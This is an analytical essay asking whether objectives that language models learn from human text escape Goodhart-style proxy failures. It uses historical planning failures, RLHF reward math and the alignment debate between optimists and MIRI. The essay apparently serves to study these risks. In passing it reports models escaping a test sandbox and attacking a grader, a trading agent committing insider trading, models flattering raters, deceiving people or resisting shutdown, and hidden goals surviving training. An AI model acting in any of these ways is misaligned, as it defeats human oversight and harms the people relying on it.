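# Do objectives learned from human data avoid the failures of narrow indicators?

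## How narrow indicators fail, and how language models get their objectives

Developers train a language model, a computer program that produces text, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output scores well on a chosen measure. Governments and firms have used measures to guide their decisions for much longer, and some of their worst mistakes were narrow-indicator failures, in which pursuing a measure that covers only part of what matters harms valuable things it leaves out.

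Researchers disagree about whether language models escape this failure. Some point to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of human writing, full of praise, blame, advice and argument about how to live. They argue that a model trained this way doesn't need a planner's short list of indicators. Others point to the later stage, in which developers train the model against scores. Each score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and can fail under hard optimization like any other proxy. Models go through both stages, and the disagreement is over which one determines how the finished model behaves.

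### Spruce and window glass

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998, reissued 2020), a study of failed state planning, describes a standard case. Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony who feared a wood shortage began measuring their forests. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, then used the number left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated the saleable timber in a standard tree of each size, checked the result against real trees, and drew up tables that let foresters estimate the stock and growth of a whole forest. The foresters wanted a large and constant volume of wood, and the state wanted the revenue. Their figures left out the leaves that peasants fed to cattle, the fruit, the bark for medicines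 and tanning, the grazing, the hunting and the charcoal making.

An incomplete description does little damage until people act on it, as foresters did when they rebuilt the forest to match their tables. They cleared the underbrush and dead trees, cut the number of species (often to one) and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. Norway spruce, which is hardy and grows fast, became the usual choice. Peasants immediately lost grazing, food and medicines. But by the foresters' own standard, the first planting was a great success because it reversed the decline in the wood supply and raised the return on the land. A crop could take eighty years to mature, so this success could last longer than a forester's career.

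The second planting grew badly. A source that Scott quotes put the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. In Scott's explanation, the first spruces had drawn on soil that the old mixed forest had enriched over a very long time, and the clearing had removed the litter, dead wood and animal life that renewed it. Stands of a single age and species also fell more easily to storms and fed the pests that specialize in spruce. Foresters put up nest boxes for birds, raised ant colonies and brought back lost species of spider, with mixed results. They kept the single-species planting that had caused the problems. Scott Alexander (2017), in *Book Review: Seeing Like A State*, thinks Scott's case against planning leaves out too much of what standard units, scientific farming and even modern timber farms have achieved.

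Narrow indicators also failed in Soviet industry, where managers earned bonuses for fulfilling the plan. The economic historian Alec Nove explains in *Problems and Prospects of the Soviet Economy* that enterprises made some 12 million distinct products, including a thousand kinds of ball and roller bearings. Central planners could not write an order for each item, so they set a single target for a whole category, such as window glass. Factories given a target in tons made glass that was too thick and heavy, and after planners switched to square metres, they made it too thin. The right thickness depends on the window, and planners had neither the time nor the information to specify it for each one. Lorries made pointless journeys to meet targets in ton-kilometres, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that chandeliers were heavy because their targets were set in tons.

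Planners tried to fix these problems by adding more indicators. They tied bonuses to the mix of products as well as the quantity, then to costs and the wage bill. Each addition caused its own distortion. Pressure to cut costs, for instance, often hindered improvements in quality. As the list grew, the indicators increasingly contradicted one another. This matters for the hope that a richer target will solve the problem, because combining many narrow measures did not produce a broad one.

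A single number does not always fail as an indicator, and Nove gives electricity as a counterexample. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever uses it, engineers can run a whole grid from one control panel, and Soviet planners managed the industry reasonably well. The risk depends on how much the number omits of what users want.

The targets also distorted the statistics. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, calls Soviet production figures a strong illustration of Goodhart's law, because officials used the same figures to record output and to control it. Official estimates put national product in 1987 at 10.8 times its 1950 level, while the US Central Intelligence Agency estimated 5.8 times. The two series counted somewhat different totals, so distorted reporting cannot explain the whole gap.

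### Four ways a measure parts from a goal

In 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce the collapse. In its model, a regulator cannot observe their goal directly, so they keep only the states of the world in which some measure exceeds a threshold.

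In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Suppose that the goal and the noise both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread. A candidate who scores 4 on the measure then has an expected true value of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this gap, whereas *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, because the regulator can use Bayes's rule to work out how far to discount the score. The two claims are compatible, since the discount corrects the regulator's expectations but does not make the candidate any better. In this simple case, harder selection still brings more of the goal,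 but less than the measure suggests.

In the extremal form, optimization moves the world into conditions where the relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so a table that estimates storm damage from its readings can be right for ordinary winds and wrong for the worst ones. Because the relation can change abruptly, observing ordinary cases gives little warning of the failure.

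In the causal form, the regulator's own intervention changes the relation between the indicator and the goal. Someone who measures the wind at a site and then builds many windmills there will slow the wind that made the site attractive. The adversarial form requires other agents, such as people, with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the bounty that British authorities in India supposedly offered for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward.

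The Soviet glass case is a clear example of the adversarial form. The planners attached an incentive to a measure, and the factories found a way to raise it that did not help the people who needed windows. German forestry shows the causal form, because the clearing altered the soil on which the yield depended. It arguably shows the extremal form too, because no one had observed how timber grows in conditions like those of vast stands of a single species and age.

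The harm to the peasants fits none of the four. The state wanted revenue from timber, and that revenue rose with the measure throughout the first planting. The peasants lost anyway because the state's goal had never included their uses of the forest. Narrow-indicator failure therefore includes the cases Goodhart's law describes, where a measure fails the person who chose it, but also cases where a measure serves that person well at other people's expense. For language models, the complaint that a score misses what its designers want needs a separate answer from the complaint that what they want leaves somebody out.

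### Where a language model's scores come from

Language models are trained in stages, and the source of the score changes from one stage to the next. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a very large corpus of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The score therefore comes from whatever people happened to write. Nobody grades the text for wisdom or decency, and the same formula applies to a cruel forum post and a kind letter. Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people use but seldom write down and that Scott calls metis, does not enter the score directly.

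The model at the end of pretraining, called the base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given an opening about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B (a large model from Meta) names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders, producing something like a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, concluded that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

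"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Lambert counts the procedure among the canonical recipes. First, contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The score at this stage measures how well the model predicts the contractors' answers.

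The next stage works from comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from better to worse, and the team fitted a reward model to these preference data: a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), a paper on training algorithms, states in its common form:

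P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer to a given prompt. If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave all predictions unchanged. A fitted score can therefore rank two answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't show whether either is acceptable.

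The next step is reinforcement learning, which gives RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) its name. The model is now called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing answers. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step and no human labels. Every score came from the reward model, which they had fitted to earlier human choices. Developers can, however, collect new comparisons on the improved policy and fit the reward model again.

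Developers seldom maximize the reward alone. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after imitation:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π gives to it, and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly the formula penalizes this movement. The best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The objective therefore keeps what the model learned from text and demonstrations as a starting point, and the rewards change it more when β is small.

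In practice β is often small. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on reward models, reports that 0.01 worked better than 0.05. Suppose the policy has moved 10 units of KL divergence from the reference model. Its typical answer is then about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference model, though the change at each token may be slight because the ratio builds up over hundreds of tokens. With β at 0.01, the penalty for this move is 0.1 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.1 points predicts a preference of 52.5% against 47.5%, so a barely noticeable gain in predicted approval is enough to offset the penalty. The exact trade-off depends on the scale of the rewards, but the penalty only discourages moving away from the reference model and does not correct the reward model's errors.

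The training procedure did improve the model in the judgment of the people whose choices shaped it. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons, and contractors who had supplied no training data showed about the same preference. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and they declined to call the result alignment with human values.

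Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and the four forms of Goodhart's law apply to it as they do to a production target set in tons of glass. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal form with a simple example. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model fitted to comparisons may pick up length as a sign of quality, and a policy trained against it will then write longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial form, the policy would actively manipulate its score. According to the paper, the models in its experiments were too weak to attempt this, and its results might not carry over to stronger ones. Experiments can measure how far true value falls when training pushes too hard against a reward model.

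Comparisons can also come from a language model. In constitutional AI, which Lambert's book treats as a kind of AI feedback, the developer writes a constitution, a statement of the values and conduct that the model should follow. A language model then picks which of two answers fits the constitution better, and its choices can train a reward model just as human choices do. An instruction to avoid harm gives little guidance without a broad understanding of what harms people. Any such understanding the judging model has comes mainly from pretraining, so the scoring itself draws on the richness of human text. However, the policy still trains against the judge's verdicts, and even a judge with good general understanding can make systematic mistakes that the policy will learn to exploit.

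With verifiable rewards, an explicit check computes the score instead of a judge. It determines whether a program passes its tests, or whether the final number in a solution matches the known answer, and whoever wrote the check decides what counts. Lambert describes this as the newest kind of later training, which Tülu 3 introduced to instruction-following models and DeepSeek R1 scaled up for reasoning. Of all the stages, this one looks most like a Soviet output target. If the final number is all that anyone wants from a calculation, the check resembles a target in kilowatt-hours and little can go wrong. But a set of software tests is more like a target for window glass, because it usually covers only part of what the program's users need and omits, for example, whether another engineer can read the code.

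### Three things called an objective

Because training uses so many scores, the phrase "the model's objective" is ambiguous. It can mean the distinctions the model represents internally and can use, such as the difference between a considerate answer and a flattering one. It can mean what training rewards, which is the score just described for each stage. Or it can mean what the trained model pursues, meaning the results its choices tend to favor, including in situations that training never covered.

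Knowing what people want is different from acting on it, as the manager of a Soviet glass factory shows. He may well have known what thickness his customers needed, but his pay under the plan depended on tonnage, so he made heavy glass. Knowing more about his customers would have changed nothing. A language model could be in the same position. After training in which length raised its score, it may still explain correctly, when asked, that longer answers are often not better. Evidence that a model represents human values in fine detail is therefore not evidence that it acts on them, and anyone who infers good conduct from it has to explain how training connects the two.

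A narrow reward also does not prove that the trained model has a narrow aim, because many different aims can produce the same high-scoring answers. For example, a model that aims to be useful and a model that aims to please its raters earn identical scores when the useful answers are also the ones raters like. More training on such cases will not favour either model on the basis of its score. Distinguishing them requires a case in which raters dislike the useful answer.

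## The argument that human text supplies rich values, and the replies

Before language models, most writers on AI risk assumed that a programmer would have to write down a machine's goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness cannot simply type the word, because code must ultimately define it in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had earlier made a similar point with a story about a device that grants wishes. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the device throws her out. He forgot to ask that she survive, and if he had asked for that, he might have forgotten to ask that she not be burned. Distance from the building is a narrow indicator of her safety, and each correction adds another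 narrow indicator, much as Soviet planners kept adding conditions to their bonuses.

Language models seem to make the list unnecessary. The optimistic argument has four steps, though few of its defenders state them all:

1. Human writing records how people judge an enormous number of cases.
2. A model has to capture those judgments in order to predict the writing well.
3. Developers can therefore use the model's own grasp of what people value when they score behaviour, and no one has to list what matters.
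4. Later training selects from what pretraining has already put there, so the finished model acts on those values.

Steps 1 and 2 are about what a model represents, step 3 is about what training rewards, and step 4 is about what the trained model pursues. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett started a long exchange over these steps by arguing that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, should make MIRI more hopeful. Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares and many others replied.

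### What the text contains

The Cosmos Institute's essay *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues that ordinary language is full of standards. Someone who makes an excuse, for example, admits that a rule exists and asks for an exception. A model that processes millions of complaints, such as posts saying that taxes are dumb, learns what people object to and how others answer them, even if no post contains a moral theory. The essay calls this a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how ideas such as help and harm are related. The institute accepts that models inherit the bad along with the good, since the same text contains threats, fraud and bullying.

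Yudkowsky objects that human text lacks the values he would most want in a very powerful machine, such as a preference for small side effects or for stopping well short of the maximum. He argues that people don't hold these values, so their writing doesn't contain them. Another participant answered that people write constantly about following instructions and accepting correction. They do, but nearly all of that writing is about agents roughly as capable as the people correcting them. Human text also largely lacks tacit knowledge.

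The two sides also mean different things by "human values". Most optimists mean what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in a given case. Yudkowsky means something closer to what he calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. GPT-4 could supply stated judgments by answering questions. Working out what people would want under those conditions would take new moral ideas and arguments, which the participant who drew this distinction thought was about as hard as original science. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that no training data could fully specify a category like "good", because people have not yet imagined most of the borderline cases.

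Barnett replied that MIRI had not said that progress required achieving the full ideal. Yudkowsky had advised building machines for limited tasks first, and had written that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Even telling a machine to cure cancer without killing the patients was considered hard. Barnett thought GPT-4 represented substantial progress on this kind of request.

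Stated judgments would do much to prevent narrow-indicator failure. The Prussian peasants did not need idealized reflection to know that they would miss their grazing, and the foresters could have learned this by asking them. Idealized reflection matters more if a machine will determine the distant future and nobody can overrule it.

### What a predictor has to learn

A model that predicts the next word of a moral argument has to represent something about how such arguments go. The Cosmos Institute adds that the literal meaning of words may be inseparable from the norms for using them, so that a model learns both together. AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope give a different reason in their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023). They argue that values must be fairly simple compared with science and technology, because almost everyone in a society understands its values and children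 learn them within a few years. People master science and technology only by dividing the work among specialists.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) compares learning values to learning faces. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because a machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks human. A person listing human values from memory may leave out the dislike of boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a network trained on photographs seldom makes that kind of mistake. Grace once saw a face made of neon green goo on the website This Person Does Not Exist, but almost none of the site's generated faces have anything obviously wrong with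 them.

Grace's argument doesn't require a machine to copy human values perfectly. People would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection, so human values cover a region rather than a point. If a machine's values fell inside that region, she argues, a future it controlled should be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other person. It then matters how far outside the region the learned values might lie. Grace expects more data to shrink that distance, unless training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share human values. The real values of such a system could be almost anything.

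Critics grant that a capable system will know what people want. Yudkowsky says he has never, since 1996, expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people will approve of. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, writes that an AI's ability to work out what humans want was "never under dispute". Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, guesses that a description of human values, which a model could learn but no programmer could easily write, would take less than a gigabyte. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI acknowledged that neither of them had predicted such good language skills so early. How much any particular model knows about morality has to be measured, but the main dispute is over what developers can do with that knowledge.

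### A target that no one has to write down

Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding values and having a usable statement of them. A machine that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so developers need a function they can consult that takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgment of how good it is. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was close to being such a function, with answers nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's, though he did not claim that it cared about human values. He claimed that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the reply as a target, and that this made specifying values easier than MIRI had suggested.

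Yudkowsky and Soares answered that their argument had always been about making a machine care. Barnett said they had misread him, because he had explicitly denied claiming that they expected understanding to be hard. The older writings partly support both accounts. In a 2017 talk, Soares told the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room after Mickey orders it to fill a cauldron. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. In a 2016 paper, he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". But he also warned in the abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. MIRI had expected both specifying values and making a machine care about them to be difficult, and Barnett's evidence bears mainly on specifying them.

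Soares replied that the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", meaning concepts that still pick out good outcomes when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can. Knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre was never the hard part, in his view. He doubts that ordinary people can single out such concepts directly either. Careful people could do it indirectly, by specifying a process for finding out what they would want, and he grants that the value-learning problem is not all that hard if this works. But he would not aim the process at a language model's imitation of a person, because small flaws in how the imitation reasons about philosophy could compound into very different outcomes.

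Other participants argued over whether it matters that the instruction "ask the model what is good" is short. One critic said that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender answered that a stranger on the phone lacks context and is too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model built into the system can use everything the system knows. Constitutional AI already benefits from this speed, since a model can judge far more answers than human raters could. But speed and context do not correct the judgments of a model that has learned people's mistakes along with their values.

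A learned measure can also be reliable on ordinary cases and still be a bad target for optimization. Soares responded to the face example by asking for the most face-like image possible. His objection depends on the difference between a generator, which produces images resembling its training photographs, and a scorer, which gives any image a number for how much it looks like a face. A search for the highest number covers all possible images, including ones unlike any photograph. With the scorers researchers have built, such searches tend to produce nightmarish patterns.

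An invented example shows how this can happen even when errors are rare. Suppose a scorer misjudges only one plan in a million, but gives each misjudged plan a higher score than any good one. Someone who picks a single plan at random will almost never meet an error. A search that draws ten million plans and keeps the one with the highest score will end on a misjudged plan with this probability:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

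The harm depends on how bad the misjudged plans are. Researchers have formal results on what happens when a system optimizes a nearly correct value function.

Grace's defenders say this reply misses her point. She claimed that learned models do not leave out important features, not that no search could fool them. People also don't use face generators by maximizing a score. One such generator produces an ordinary face even when its random input is zero, the most probable value. A planning system might similarly generate plausible plans and use the scorer to choose among them. Critics accept that staying close to familiar examples prevents the worst results, but say this trades quality for typicality. A system limited to familiar plans can't do anything very new, and many of the benefits people hope for from advanced AI would require new plans.

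In practice, RLHF combines a generator, the reference model, with a scorer, the reward model. Training is more like sampling ordinary faces when the penalty coefficient β is high, and more like searching for the most face-like image when β is low. The analogy therefore can't settle the question for language models, which requires evidence of how true value changes as developers optimize harder.

The judge also has to foresee what a plan will do. Belrose and Pope write that language models can already morally evaluate complex actions that a superintelligence might take. Samin replies that the models can evaluate only the consequences someone presents to them, and that seeing all the consequences of a superhuman plan takes intelligence as well as moral knowledge. Human raters have the same weakness, so a sufficiently capable planner could get a high score from them with a result that only looks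 good.

### From knowing to caring

Even if the training target is good, the trained model might not pursue it. Belrose and Pope expect that it will, because they think models learn morality early. They write that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Soares accused them of confusing what an AI can figure out with what it will care about. Pope answered that their argument was about the order of learning. In his view, human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a system that improves gradually will adopt them before it can destroy civilization.

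A Cosmos Institute essay argues that a base model can already write helpfully or cruelly, depending on the prompt, and that later training selects the helpful response as the default. As evidence, it cites a 2026 study that compared how well base models and their later-trained versions predicted human choices in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where people reciprocate and retaliate, base models predicted better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The later-trained versions did better in single-round games. These results fit the idea that later training narrows a wide range of human conduct, but the study measured how well models predict people, so it is better evidence about what models represent than about what they pursue.

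The institute raises the objection that being able to play both a saint and a villain does not make an actor a saint. It answers that later training works because of this range. If so, the range would also help training produce bad conduct. The institute also concedes in the essay that surprisingly little further training can remove a model's safeguards, but holds that the model's knowledge of norms survives.

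In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn good and bad in pretraining and that later training quickly pushes them into a "good attractor", a stable pattern of good behaviour. He cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who added a lie detector to the training reward and cut a model's lying from 25% to 5%. He also cites an experiment in which a trading agent built on ChatGPT learned of a coming merger and, under pressure from colleagues to make money, bought the shares illegally. He thinks the agent inferred that its managers wanted the trade, and he points out that explicit instructions for such misconduct raised its rate to nearly 100%, while instructions against it lowered the rate to nearly 0%.

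This supports his narrower thesis that models do what their developers intend. It fits poorly with the idea of a good attractor, because a model with a firm aversion to illegal trading would not do it nearly 100% of the time when told to go ahead. Obedience also doesn't help people like the Prussian peasants, whose needs were never part of the goal.

Critics say a model can know what people value without caring about it because training corrects beliefs and values in different ways. A reasoning defect that causes errors in astrophysics will probably cause errors in economics too, so training on many different tasks will expose it. But a model that is indifferent to human welfare can still make excellent predictions about both subjects and about people's moral opinions. Training for accurate prediction therefore does not in itself make a model care, and developers have to instil caring separately.

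Training against a reward may not be enough either. Belrose and Pope argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score, would tend to eliminate a secret plan to kill people because it could reuse the circuits behind the plan for more productive work. Samin answers that a capable system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to score well during training, so gradient descent would improve its ability to score without changing the goal. Much depends on whether the hidden goal reduces the model's performance at all, because training can act only on differences that show up in the score.

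Soares likens training to natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants. People now understand this but use birth control anyway because, Soares says, they came to care about other things that once went along with reproduction. He adds that an AI could learn a person's way of thinking without adopting their loyalties. For example, an AI trained to reason like the mathematician John von Neumann might use that reasoning to conclude that it isn't human and should work out what it wants before helping humans, who are strangers to it.

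Pope rejects the evolutionary comparison because natural selection and gradient descent work through different causal mechanisms. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, explains one difference that bears directly on values. Natural selection could not direct human motives at genetic fitness itself, because until recently people had no concept of it. Language models acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, so later training can attach motives to them. Carlsmith thinks this makes human-like motives more likely, but accepts that a model can understand a concept without acting on it.

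Some participants doubted that anyone could test for "caring". One asked what knowledge of a model's inner workings could justify the claim that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having any. Another, who shares MIRI's worry, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but asked whether that care would hold up alongside other motives, in unfamiliar situations and under much heavier optimization. This question has the advantage that experimenters can vary those conditions.

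### Whether the match has to be exact

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. They say the world such a system would most like would be worthless to people, and a superintelligent system could bring it about. Carlsmith, who replied shortly before joining the AI developer Anthropic, sees behind this argument an older assumption that an AI's motives have to be exactly right. He accepts the assumption for what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that optimizes the future as hard as it can and accepts no correction, and he doubts that current methods could make such a system safe. But he doesn't think developers should be trying to build one.

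Carlsmith's aim is an AI that follows instructions safely. Its most important motives would be refusals, such as refusing to deceive its overseers or copy itself out of their control. Refusing to lie is different from trying to minimize the total number of lies in the world. Because a refusal does not involve searching for a maximum, an AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty might still be safe. He compares this with image classifiers, which are often reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar pictures, although people can construct images that fool them and would not fool a human.

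He worries that an AI with some long-term goal may look for the nearest harmful plan that its refusals do not cover. Strange motives also make its behaviour harder to predict in new situations, including the first one in which a mistake would be catastrophic. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives, and if developers ever have to, he wants them to move quickly to something safer. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a correctable AI to a sovereign one for now, but they expect attempts to build it to fail because a system with almost any long-term goal has an incentive to resist correction.

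Carlsmith's defence assumes less about the values a model learns from human text than the four-step argument does. Those values don't have to be accurate enough to steer the future, as long as the model's refusals limit what it will do in pursuit of any target.

### What would count against each side

The Cosmos Institute names two observations that would refute its view. One is that base models are no more likely to behave like humans under some prompts than under others. The other is that developers can align a system trained without human language, demonstrations or feedback as easily as they can align a language model. The view passes both tests too easily, because critics already accept that models represent human norms, and a system with no human input would have no way to learn what people want. A better test of step 4 would be to take a model that can explain why a flattering answer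 is worse than an honest one, train it on ratings that favour flattery, and see which answer it gives. If it gives the flattering answer, knowing why honesty is better did not stop it from learning to flatter.

The institute's account also does not easily rule out bad behaviour. It discusses Anthropic's report on Mythos, a model from April 2026 that broke out of a restricted environment during testing and posted details of its method on public websites. In another test, Mythos tried to attack a grading model that had rejected its work. The essay interprets this behaviour as a product of human failings, much like those of a desperate employee who cuts corners. But a theory that attributes good behaviour to inherited virtue and bad behaviour to inherited vice fits almost anything a model might do. Human motives would not make the behaviour harmless either, since Soviet factory managers also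 had human motives for making glass too heavy.

Garriga-Alonso's argument is easier to refute. He argues that models are not yet clever enough to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and that no one has seen them plot a takeover there. Finding such plots in ordinary use would count heavily against his argument. Belrose and Pope expect systems to learn human values before they gain dangerous abilities, so a system that had those abilities but disregarded human values would count against their view.

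The pessimists' view is harder to test on current systems. Soares notes that squirrels do not invent birth control, but that this is little evidence that smarter squirrels wouldn't. He likewise sees the good behaviour of current models as little evidence about smarter ones. Carlsmith objects that people worried about alignment often learn from the bad cases and ignore the good ones. He argues that if the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, was evidence that alignment is hard, then the absence of more such incidents is evidence that it is easier. He also observed in 2025 that when models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they had mostly done so for reasons a person could recognize, such as completing a task, though he warned that this could change fast.

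When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on data up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with something like coherent extrapolated volition. But he called the test tangential, and a success would show that the model could think well about values, not that it cared about them.

Other results would bear more directly on the pessimists' claims. The worry about search would weaken if an extensive search found the options a learned scorer rates highest and people still approved of them after careful inspection. The worry about caring would weaken if models kept behaving well as they gained new abilities and real opportunities to escape oversight. The participant who framed caring as robustness named a test that researchers could run much sooner. He would change his mind somewhat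 if developers built models that users could not trick into breaking their rules, without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

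## Theorems about optimizing an imperfect proxy

A theorem about proxies shows what happens to true value, given assumptions about how a measure is wrong and how strongly it is optimized. Most known results are discouraging. People who defend learned values can accept the mathematics, but they have to name an assumption that fails for a model trained on human text.

### A score that helps and then harms

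*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by the economist Gans (2026), describes a model that can give only three answers to a prompt. At first it gives answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. The chance that an answer is acceptable is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The reward model gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. It scores A at 0.62, B at 0.48 and C at 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score.

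This reward model looks good on the model's ordinary output. It ranks the two common answers correctly, and its scores correlate with acceptability at 0.88. A developer who checked 20 ordinary answers would see no examples of C about two-thirds of the time.

The best policy under a KL penalty, as before, weights each answer's starting probability by e^(b × score), with b standing for 1/β. Gans gives the mean acceptability before training, 0.743, and its limit as b grows, 0.4. The rows between are not his, but they follow from his formula by arithmetic:

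| b | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean score | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 160 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The mean score rises throughout the table, while acceptability rises and then falls. Answer B scores 0.16 points below C, the top-scoring answer, and A scores only 0.02 below it, so mild optimization mostly removes B, which is an improvement. The small gap between A and C starts to matter at higher values of b, and from about b = 121 the trained model is worse than the untrained one. Distance from the starting point is a poor warning sign, since the model has moved only 1.6 units of KL divergence at b = 160.

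A base model trained on human text might produce C far less often than 2% of the time, but that would only delay the problem. If C started at one in a million, it would catch up with A at about b = 655 instead of 160. A better defence of learned values is that a reward model that captures what people want in rich detail would not give the worst answer the highest score. Gans proves that when the score equals true acceptability, training at any strength never lowers mean acceptability. This defence depends on whether the reward model is accurate about the answers it scores highest, which a high correlation over ordinary answers does not show.

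### When the proxy leaves something out

Gans's reward model included acceptability but weighted it badly. Planners more often left things out of the measure altogether, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models that mistake mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A machine increases, step by step, the value of a proxy that depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for a limited resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

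Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above that level, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The omitted attributes can all reach their minimum without the person being worse off overall, so a second theorem covers total value. It gives the exact condition under which every incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while total value stays above a fixed level.

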